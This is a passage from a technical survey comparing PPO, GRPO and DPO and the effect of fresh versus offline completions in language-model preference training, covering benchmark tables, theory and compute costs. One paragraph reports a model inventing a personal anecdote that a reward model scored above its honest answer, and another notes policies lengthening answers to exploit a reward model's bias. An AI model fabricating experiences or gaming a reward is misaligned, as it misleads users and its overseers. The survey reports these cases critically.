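Basic PPO halved the model's programming performance on APPS, so testing it alone would have made RL look harmful. But on HH-RLHF, basic PPO already achieved most of the gain and beat DPO, which scored 0.611. Ivison and colleagues also got good results with batches of 64 and a fixed reference model, though they did normalise advantages. The additions therefore seem to matter more on hard tasks with all-or-nothing rewards than in ordinary preference training.

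### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The gap between PPO and DPO varied across experiments from 2025. In Malik and colleagues' tests, PPO using reward models trained only on the Tülu 3 preference data did no better than DPO trained on the same data. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments with Pythia 1B, PPO's win rate was about 19 points higher than DPO's.

The most recent comparison, *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), tested both methods against a new one. It trained Qwen2.5 7B on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, tuning β and the learning rate for each method. The table shows win rates against the starting model, with standard deviations over three seeds after the ±.

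| Method | HH-RLHF: win rate, judged by GPT-5.2 | HH-RLHF: score from a separate reward model | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 6.6 ± 0.3 | 69.1% |
| PPO | 80.9% ± 3.0 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 72.5% |
| GRPO | 81.6% ± 1.9 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 74.2% |
| RLOO | 84.6% ± 1.2 | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 69.2% |

On HH-RLHF, DPO beat PPO and GRPO when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but lost to both when the judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model not used in training. On UltraFeedback, PPO and GRPO did better than DPO, but RLOO, another RL method, did not. He et al. conclude that neither RL nor DPO is consistently better. In a further test with Tülu 3 8B SFT and another dataset, again judged by GPT-5.2, DPO had a win rate of 65.8%, against 63.2% for RLOO and 62.6% for GRPO. The reward model in that test started from the same Tülu checkpoint as the policy, so a difference in their starting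 models can't explain RL's lower scores.

He and colleagues also found that, on HH-RLHF, DPO's accuracy at ordering held-out preference pairs kept improving as the policy's KL distance from the reference model grew, while its win rate peaked and then fell. GRPO's reward and win rate rose together over the range they tested. DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same KL distance when both were close to the reference model.

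Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well the policy ranks text that other models wrote, which is also what the DPO loss trains it to do. The win rate depends on text the policy writes itself. A developer who stops DPO when held-out accuracy levels off could therefore stop too late. To notice this, the developer needs to generate and judge some completions during training.

### Why there should be a gap at all

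A reward model adds no information to the preference data. Everything it has learned from the pairs was available to DPO too, and sampling new completions adds no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, and that training always finds the optimum. Fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it leads to the same policy as DPO, so the detour gains nothing. (With a reference model, the proof also assumes that the network can represent DPO's ideal solution.)

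Their experiments contradict the theorem's prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so that differences between PPO and DPO as optimisers could not affect the result. They trained one policy offline on the human preference pairs. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, and sampled 25 summaries per post. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair for DPO. With equal numbers of gradient steps, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the preference data or only part of it. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. The experiment isolates the benefit of the reward model and new samples, and does not test whether PPO would add a further benefit.

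Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations and test some of them.

Fresh completions might be useful in themselves. The researchers reply that the new pairs are redundant because a reward model trained on the old pairs labels them. That only limits what a perfect learner could gain, and real training might still benefit from redundant examples, just as filling in extra cells makes a Sudoku easier. To test this, the researchers added prompts that nearly tripled the number of new pairs, and the win rate barely rose. This is evidence against a benefit from quantity alone, but it doesn't test freshness, which other experiments vary directly.

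Offline DPO might also fail to keep the policy close to the reference model, because its loss measures the log-ratios only on recorded completions. This probably contributes to the gap, but both policies in the experiment used the same form of regularisation, and earlier studies found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, with pairs written only by the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online training still improved a finished DPO policy, but online training from the starting model now only matched offline DPO. They expected the match, since training from the starting model amounts to relabelling samples like those already in the dataset. The result also suggests that part of the original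 gap came from training the offline policy on summaries that other models had written.

Finally, reward models might generalise better. On held-out pairs, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than one built from a policy's log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference model reduced accuracy further. The three ranked the same way in best-of-N selection. All three started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs, so the difference in generalisation still needs an explanation.

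### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, a model judging a route needs to check only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model producing a route needs to know which way to turn at every junction.

The argument also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. A limited set of preference pairs may then be enough to learn a simple rule for judging responses. RL searches only for policies that do well under that rule, while DPO has to pick from all the policies the network can express. With unlimited preference data, RL's advantage would disappear, because the pairs alone would determine the right policy.

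This explanation predicts no gap on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan. Online training improved the DPO policy by about 1 point at most. In the second, a summary's quality was measured by its word overlap with one particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would have to know that text, and could then copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

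Both results fit the prediction, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the overlap task, the reward model can't see the human summary, so its scores may have been too poor to help, regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. Much smaller reward models selected summaries about as well as reward models the size of the policy, which also fits the hypothesis. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

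### How well DPO's implicit reward generalises

If a DPO-trained policy learns preferences less well than a reward model does, its implicit reward should be less accurate. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit rewards with trained reward models, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

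The explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of the experiments on the dataset used for training and in 95% of those on other datasets. Under distribution shift, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The explicit model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the answers changed, to new ones from Llama 3 8B models.

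The second kind of change resembles the policy's drift during RL. To test the consequences, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for two further rounds of DPO on its own completions. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. It rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new pairs and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

These findings agree with Swamy and colleagues' on unfamiliar text but not on familiar text. If judging is easier to learn, an explicit reward model should also do better on held-out pairs from its own dataset. Swamy and colleagues found this with summaries, but Lin and colleagues did not with mostly conversational data. Training also differed, as Lin and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs and the reward model for one. The evidence that explicit reward models generalise better is therefore stronger than the evidence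 for why they do.

*Ultra-DPO* relies on the implicit reward despite this weakness. It adds to the DPO loss a small RL term that scores the policy's own completions by their implicit reward. He et al. checked these scores by sampling two completions per prompt and asking GPT-5.2 which was better. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-5.2 60.3% of the time early in training and 54.6% at the end, compared with 50% by chance.

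This weak signal helped when the extra term had a small weight. At a weight of 0.03, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 87.8%, higher than that of every other method in the comparison. At 0.05, it reached 86.9% and then collapsed to 54.9%, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%. The loss still included human preference pairs, but they did not prevent the collapse.

### When each method should win

The theorem about equal results assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and studies *misspecified* networks, meaning those for which no parameter setting gives the true reward or the ideal policy. The results below assume perfect optimisation and unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

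| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the ideal policy** | RL and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RL is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

When only the policy network is too limited to represent the ideal policy, RL first learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy that best fits the recorded preferences, which may not be the one that earns the highest reward. Collecting new pairs during training doesn't always fix this. When only the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, RL optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still reach the ideal policy because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

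Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat RL when the policy and reward model are limited in the same way. The proof is weaker support for online DPO in practice, because it assumes true preference labels for new completions, which provide information that a reward model trained once on old pairs lacks. The online DPO that Swamy and colleagues tested had no such labels.

Shi and colleagues tested the cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing safety classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. RL did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited. Online DPO also did better when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

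### Why the policy has the harder target

In practice, the reward model and the policy are often networks of similar size. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is then more likely to fall short, because it has to learn more. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to take account of everything that might follow. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by a factor proportional to exp(q/β). For the last token, q is the reward itself. For any earlier token,

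q(token) = β log E[ exp( q(next token) / β ) ]

where the expectation is over the next token that the reference model would write.

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it cites a source and 0 if it doesn't, and β = 1. The reference model cites a source in 90% of answers with one opening and 10% of answers with another. Averaging e^reward over the reference model's continuations gives 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55 for the first opening and 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17 for the second, so the ideal policy should raise the odds of the first opening relative to the second by a factor of about 2.2. A reward model only has to recognise a citation, but the policy also has to learn how likely each opening is to lead to one.

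A second theorem shows how this can make DPO need more data. It concerns a task with two-token answers, where only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, while DPO's error can't shrink faster than d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so the reward model's error could be roughly 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

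The advantage depends on fitting the reward model with a method that searches for a small set of relevant features, which ordinary reward model training does not do. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method of this kind, but its proven error bound is no better than d/n when the dataset is large enough for the limit on DPO to apply. The theorem therefore proves that a gap is possible but does not predict its size for real models. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and the difference was larger with less data, which gives the theory some practical support.

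The framework can explain several results. PPO did well in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, where test cases give an exact reward. Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments because the reward model was weak. But these explanations came after the results, and nobody had measured which network was misspecified. When both networks are imperfect, the theory allows either method to perform better.

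### The size of the gap and its cost

PPO improves general chat and benchmark performance only slightly over DPO for the extra compute it uses. In Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO but took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. DPO took nine hours on 128 or 256 chips. A faster version of PPO, which generated completions in larger batches, cut training from 60 hours to 12 but scored 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO.

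He and colleagues counted 18.7 GPU-hours for DPO, 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO, including reward model training. DPO also had the highest win rate in those runs, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

Better preference data can improve DPO's results about as much as switching to PPO, with less computation. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. When Ivison and colleagues chose the preferred answers by averaging the separate scores instead of using the overall one, DPO's result rose from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain equal to PPO's average lead over DPO. DPO's results ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets they tried. A team with a mediocre dataset and no working RL system would probably do better to improve the data first. The case for RL is stronger in summarisation, where the measured gaps are larger, and in programming, where tests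 can replace the reward model.

Tuning could change these estimates in either direction. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL weights and several batch settings for PPO. They tuned on two of the five datasets and used the chosen settings for all five. He and colleagues searched 24 combinations for DPO and 15 each for PPO, GRPO and RLOO, although PPO has more settings to get wrong. They also had to modify PPO to make it stable, for example by training the value model alone for the first 50 steps. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO and got much higher scores than earlier papers had reported for it, so some of the published gaps may reflect poorly tuned DPO. A fair test could give both methods the same total budget, including failed runs, which would allow several DPO runs for each PPO run.

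The choice of benchmarks matters as much. PPO's average lead in the Tülu 2 comparison is 0.7 points, but it would be 1.3 without the truthfulness category and 0.2 without coding. The best time to stop training also depends on the benchmark. Over three epochs of PPO, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, while GSM8K accuracy peaked after one epoch and performance on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, peaked after half an epoch.

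Comparisons on identical data also leave out one of PPO's advantages. Once a reward model exists, PPO needs only prompts, so it can train on questions that have no preference data. DPO can use such prompts only if a person or a reward model labels completions to them. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the GSM8K training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the test set rose from 46% before preference training to 62%.

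The extra prompts helped general performance much less. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the mix lowered the best Tülu 2 average from 62.8 to 62.4 and the Llama 3 average from 65.8 to 58.9. PPO with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model also did worse in mathematics on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, possibly because the reward model could not score the answers to them correctly. PPO can use unlabelled prompts, but it still needs a reward model that scores the answers accurately.

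## Experiments that vary how fresh the training completions are

A comparison between PPO and offline DPO changes both the loss and the source of the completions, so either could explain a better result from PPO. Several groups have therefore kept the loss fixed and changed only which model generated the completions, or how long before the update it generated them. Fresh completions usually helped a good deal, and they could be several updates old without much harm. Work from 2025 and 2026 also found cases where completions from other models worked as well or better.

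### The early evidence

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, trained small models on tasks whose true reward they defined. They sampled between 64 and 256 completions at a time and used 64 for each update, so with the largest batches the last update used completions that were three updates old. When the true reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher completions led to faster learning and a higher true reward. When it favoured answers of average length, which the starting model often wrote, freshness made little difference. The reward model had learned from the same preference data that offline methods use, so extra preference judgements can't explain the gain.

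Reusing completions hurt performance less than sampling too many in advance. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each completion as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to clipping. They also tested an online version of DPO, which beat both offline DPO and PPO on the short-answer tasks.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss throughout. IPO is a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger gaps. A large preference model replaced the human judge. On all four datasets, the online policy reached a higher peak win rate than the offline one, and it generally did better at the same KL distance from the starting model.

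They then tested possible explanations. In the most informative test, they saved every preference pair from an online run. Training the same starting model on those pairs in their original order reproduces the run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Shuffling the pairs produces an offline dataset with the same prompts, completions and labels. Training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the original preference data, except with the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. So a wider range of completions can't explain most of the online advantage. The policy has to train on each pair while it is still likely to write something similar. A little shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling made the results much worse.

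Better completions didn't close the gap either. When Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the finished online policy's own answers, a new policy trained on it improved only slightly on the starting model. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million, narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Training the policy only to imitate the better completion of each pair still left a gap on most datasets, although with that loss the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. The order of the pairs may therefore matter partly because some losses lower the probability of the rejected completion.

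### Refreshing the completions every s updates

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the range from offline to online training on a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one copy of the policy and used a second to generate completions, copying the first's parameters to the second after every s updates. Setting s = 1 gives online training. If the parameters are never copied, the starting model generates all the completions and training is offline. Even the offline run used completions from the policy's own starting point, so the experiment tests the effect of the completions' age, not the effect of using completions from other sources.

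The experiments used two kinds of training task. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. For general requests, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. One column of the table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, for the policies trained on mathematics. The others show results for the policies trained on general requests, with the judge named in each heading.

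| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

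(In the paper, the headings of two chat columns appear to have changed places. The form of the error margins and a second table of results support the order above.)

In mathematics, offline DPO gained 6.3 points, and every method that used fresher completions gained between 9.8 and 11.5. The standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points, calculated from many sampled answers per trained model, not from repeated training runs. They are too large to rank the last few methods, but the gap to offline DPO is probably real. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO achieved a little under half of online DPO's gain according to one judge and about a quarter according to the other.

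Semi-online training came close to online training on most measures, except Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where s = 10 scored 7 points below online DPO. The workable refresh interval also depended on the task. Refreshing every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but was too unstable in chat, where training used only 1,000 prompts and went through them all in 32 updates. Semi-online training also lets developers generate completions in parallel, which can reduce the hardware needed.

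Once the completions were fresh, the choice of loss mattered much less. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval and higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o. In mathematics, pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one in DPO made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to that version.

Two details of the set-up may exaggerate the effect of freshness. In mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed. Ackermann and colleagues found that updating the reference could account for most of an apparent gain, so the 5-point gap in mathematics may not come entirely from newer completions. The chat runs all kept the reference fixed, but they trained for up to 1,500 updates, enough to go through the 1,000 prompts about 47 times. The online policy generated new answers on each pass. If the offline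 run reused one set of answers, as the paper's description of offline DPO implies, repetition as well as staleness harmed its results.

### The borrowed reward model

Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model from Nexusflow. Their results show that a reward model built elsewhere can work in RL. GRPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 27.3% to 75.2%, even though it uses the sizes of the scores and not just their order.

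But the reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, so the policies' answers grew longer during training. The researchers left the training reward uncorrected, then chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 other prompts. AlpacaEval's win rates are also adjusted for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. The judges may still share other preferences with Athene-RM-8B, such as for certain kinds of formatting.

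Online DPO on general requests had a larger drawback outside chat, lowering Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Measuring only chat quality would not have revealed this drop. When the researchers added mathematics problems to the same run and used the checking program for those, accuracy reached 57.3%. The AlpacaEval win rate, with GPT-4o as judge, was 65.6%, slightly higher than after training on chat alone.

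### Sudden divergences in DPO

For a fixed pair, DPO's gradient has no sampling noise, which might suggest that DPO runs are stable. Lanchantin and colleagues instead report frequent instabilities in which learning suddenly diverged. They suspect the optimiser, Adam, which divides each parameter's average gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant ε:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (typical size + ε)

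The division keeps the steps about the same size even when the gradients become tiny. Suppose a parameter's gradients have shrunk to about 10⁻⁶ and now consist mostly of noise. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the parameter can still take almost full-sized steps. With ε = 10⁻⁴, its steps are about 1% as large. Raising ε made collapses less common, and the researchers used the larger value in their mathematics runs. The larger value also slowed learning, which they could offset with a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size.

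In mathematics, online DPO could also make answers too short. Early in training, the policy's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the chosen completions tended to be shorter. With a fixed reference model, some policies learned to write extremely short answers and became less accurate. Updating the reference model reduced this risk. A policy that trains on its own answers can strengthen an accidental pattern like this with every round, whereas the pattern in a fixed dataset stays the same size.

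The researchers report that divergences were frequent in their experience of tuning, but they don't give a count. Their report shows that DPO can be unstable, but not whether it fails more often than GRPO.

### How much the preference model contributes

Iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new completions over a few rounds, usually adds a reward model to label them. Offline DPO on human pairs doesn't use one. Better results from the iterative method could therefore come from better labels as well as fresher completions.

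*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that the preference model is a key factor. The experiments started with dialogue data from HH-RLHF, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to define the true preferences, and trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A separate preference model, which started from the same checkpoint as the policy, estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did and was better at picking the best and worst of several new answers.

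Their method, DP3O, gives offline DPO the benefit of this model without generating any new completions. Let p be the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the recorded preference, and p̂ the probability from the separate model. DP3O minimises

L = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p), where t = α + (1 − α) · p̂

With α = 1, the target t is always 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. With α = 0, the policy learns to match the separate model's probability, p̂. If that model gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of being better, training stops widening the implicit reward margin once it reaches 1, while ordinary DPO would keep widening it. If a judge mislabelled the pair and p̂ is only 0.2, DP3O trains the policy to prefer the rejected answer. Intermediate values of α combine the recorded label with the model's estimate, and every tested value below 1 did better than ordinary DPO.

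The table shows results for the larger policy, including tests in which the researchers randomly reversed some preference labels. Each win rate is the average of two, one against the starting model's answers and one against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Method | Win rate, no reversed labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
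| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but without reversed labels it closed only half of the gap in win rate and about a third of the gap in true reward. The rest of each gap may come from fresh completions, or from training on the best and worst of eight answers instead of whichever two were in the dataset.

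Other experiments held the preference model constant and still found a large benefit from fresh completions. Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B to label both the offline and online pairs, and in mathematics they used the same checking program for both kinds of run. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, a single preference model labelled every pair before the shuffle. A separate preference model can explain part of the advantage of iterative DPO over offline DPO on human labels, but it can't explain the gaps in these two studies.

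Researchers partly disagree about why a better preference model helps. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier work overlooked the preference model's quality, but Tang and colleagues had measured it and also found that separate preference models ordered pairs more accurately than policies did. Among Tang and colleagues' offline policies, however, a policy's accuracy at ordering pairs had little relation to the quality of its answers. DP3O improved both accuracy and answer quality by changing the labels that the policy learned from, so the gain in accuracy may not have caused the better answers.

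Fresh completions can make bad labels more harmful, as the column with 45% reversed labels shows. With labels that poor, the preference model ranked answers badly. Iterative DPO trained on the new answers it ranked highest and lowest, and the resulting policy was much worse than the starting model. The reversed labels also hurt offline DPO, but it still improved slightly on the starting model, perhaps because it used the recorded pairs and did not search for answers that the faulty preference model ranked highly.

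### Completions from a stronger model

A policy's own completions match what it is likely to write, but they can't be much better than the policy. A stronger model can write better completions, though they match the policy less closely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these two sources in *InCo-DPO*. For each prompt, they sampled five completions either from the policy before training or from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. A reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst of the five, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The completions stayed fixed during training, so every run was offline in Lanchantin and colleagues' terms. The experiment therefore tests the effect of who wrote the completions, and gives little evidence about how often to refresh them.

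For a version of Mistral 7B with instruction tuning but no preference training, the stronger model's completions gave clearly better results on AlpacaEval than the policy's own. For models whose developers had already tuned them more thoroughly, the policy's own completions did slightly better. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after training.

| Policy | Qwen's completions | The policy's own completions | InCo-DPO |
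|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.7% | 50.4% | 56.1% |

AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so differences of about a point mean little. The gap for Gemma 2 9B also appeared with other prompts and other stronger models, ranging from 0.3 to 11.2 points. It was largest with completions from Athene-70B, which gave a win rate of only 57.2%. Completions from a strong model can therefore be risky training data, even when a reward model chooses among them.

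In InCo-DPO, the stronger model, Qwen, writes the first two, four or eight tokens of an answer and the policy, Gemma, writes the rest. Wang and colleagues measure how well an answer matches the policy with a weight based on each token's probability under the policy. The weight is about 0.9 for Gemma's own answers, 0.54 for Qwen's and 0.90 for the combined ones. Starting answers with a few of Qwen's tokens raised the average reward while keeping the text almost as probable under the policy as its own answers.

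One of their examples shows that a higher reward need not mean a more truthful answer. The prompt asks for a specific time when the writer made a positive difference to someone's life. Gemma's own answer explained that a language model has no such experiences, and ArmoRM scored it 0.08. When the answer had to begin with "A few years ago", Gemma invented a story about tutoring a girl in mathematics, and the score rose to 0.23. ArmoRM labelled the training pairs, so DPO would favour the invented story, though an AlpacaEval judge may or may not prefer it.

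### Learning from the gap within a pair

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair mainly needs one completion to be clearly better than the other, and that neither needs to be good. This is because DPO can learn the direction of the difference and improve the model beyond the better completion.

A small experiment used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer. Instruction tuning on answers with 3 headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred 3 headings to 2 raised it to 81, so that nearly every word was a heading, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. Pairs with 3 headings on each side made almost no difference. The examples that taught the model to write more headings contained fewer than it already wrote.

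The main experiment used Tülu 3 8B SFT, the starting model in Malik and colleagues' PPO tests. For each prompt, a small Qwen or Llama model generated the chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family generated the rejected one, and no judge checked which was better. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Training data for DPO | Chosen model's own score | Policy's score after DPO |
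|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The original Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

In the original Tülu 3 data, much stronger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them. Pairs from two small models performed as well, though the policy wrote none of the completions. Relabelling these pairs with GPT-4o lowered the score only from 63.4 to 62.9. The same method also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B, and the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 later adopted it.

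To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The policy's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers beyond the policy's own level brought little further gain. The policy got worse on two datasets, in which the chosen answers came from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable during those runs. The researchers suggest that the rejected answers were so much better than the policy's own that making them less probable taught it to avoid good behaviour.

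They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Represent the correct rule, the student and the two teachers as directions in a space with many dimensions, and measure each one's quality by its cosine with the correct rule. Write a₀ for the student's cosine, a₊ for the better teacher's and a₋ for the worse one's. Training on the teachers' disagreements helps if

(a₊ − a₋) · (1 − a₀²) > a₀ · E

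where E measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so training helps as long as E is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, and E is usually small. Training for too long still does harm, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors.

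This proof assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models trained on similar text may well share some. The experiments also compare pairs from small models with the mostly off-policy Tülu 3 data, not with fresh completions from the policy. They show that a policy can reach the Tülu 3 level without fresh completions, but not whether fresh completions would have taken it further. Malik and colleagues' results hint that the extra gain might be small for this model, since PPO did no better than DPO in their experiments when both relied on the Tülu 3 data.

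### Which findings conflict

Some of these results differ mainly because the starting models differ. In the InCo-DPO experiments, a Mistral model without preference training gained more from a stronger model's text, while the well-tuned Llama and Gemma models gained slightly more from their own. Similarly, delta learning raised Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet had preference training, by 6.2 points, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained only 0.4 points on a similar set of benchmarks when trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's. A model early in its training can learn from almost any sensible comparison, but a well-tuned one seems to need comparisons between answers it might write itself.

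Tajwar and colleagues found that freshness helped most when the starting model rarely wrote good answers. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, but the two studies sampled differently. Tajwar and colleagues refreshed the completions as the policy improved, while Wang and colleagues sampled them only once, from the starting model. If good answers are rare at the start, a single round of sampling will find few of them. The studies describe different remedies for this shortage. Repeated sampling can find more good answers as the policy improves, and a stronger model can supply them straight away.

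Results also depend on the choice of test. Lanchantin and colleagues also began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and even their offline DPO run doubled its AlpacaEval win rate. The delta learning run on that model raised the win rate only from 24.9% to 25.7%, but left mathematics accuracy about the same. Online training on general requests improved chat performance far more but lowered mathematics accuracy by 12 points. Neither result shows which data source is better overall.

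Findings on the quality gap within pairs are harder to reconcile. Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap led to better policies, but Tang and colleagues found that it did not. They paired completions from an early and a late checkpoint of an online run, which gave a wide gap, but these pairs worked no better than pairs from the late checkpoint alone. Pairs with at least one completion from the starting model did better, so closeness to the policy seemed to matter more than the gap. Their results also conflict with the result for Mistral, because their starting model had also had only instruction tuning, yet it gained little from better answers written by another policy.

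The harm that Geng and colleagues saw from Qwen's largest models suggests a possible explanation. Even the early checkpoint in Tang and colleagues' experiment had improved through online training, so the rejected answers may often have been better than anything the starting model would write. Pushing those answers down could have cancelled the benefit of the wide gap. The studies also differ in loss, model family and model size (770 million parameters in one, 8 billion in the other). Training one model on pairs that separately vary the gap, the author and the age of the completions would show which of the three matters.

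## Repeated runs: how much results vary from one run to the next

Many of the gaps between methods in the experiments so far are only a point or two, and most are based on one training run per method. Training the same model again on the same data with a different *random seed*, the number from which the software derives its random choices, gives a somewhat different result. A one-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference between methods unless this run-to-run variance is small. RL involves more random choices than offline DPO, so its results probably vary more.

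### Where the randomness comes from

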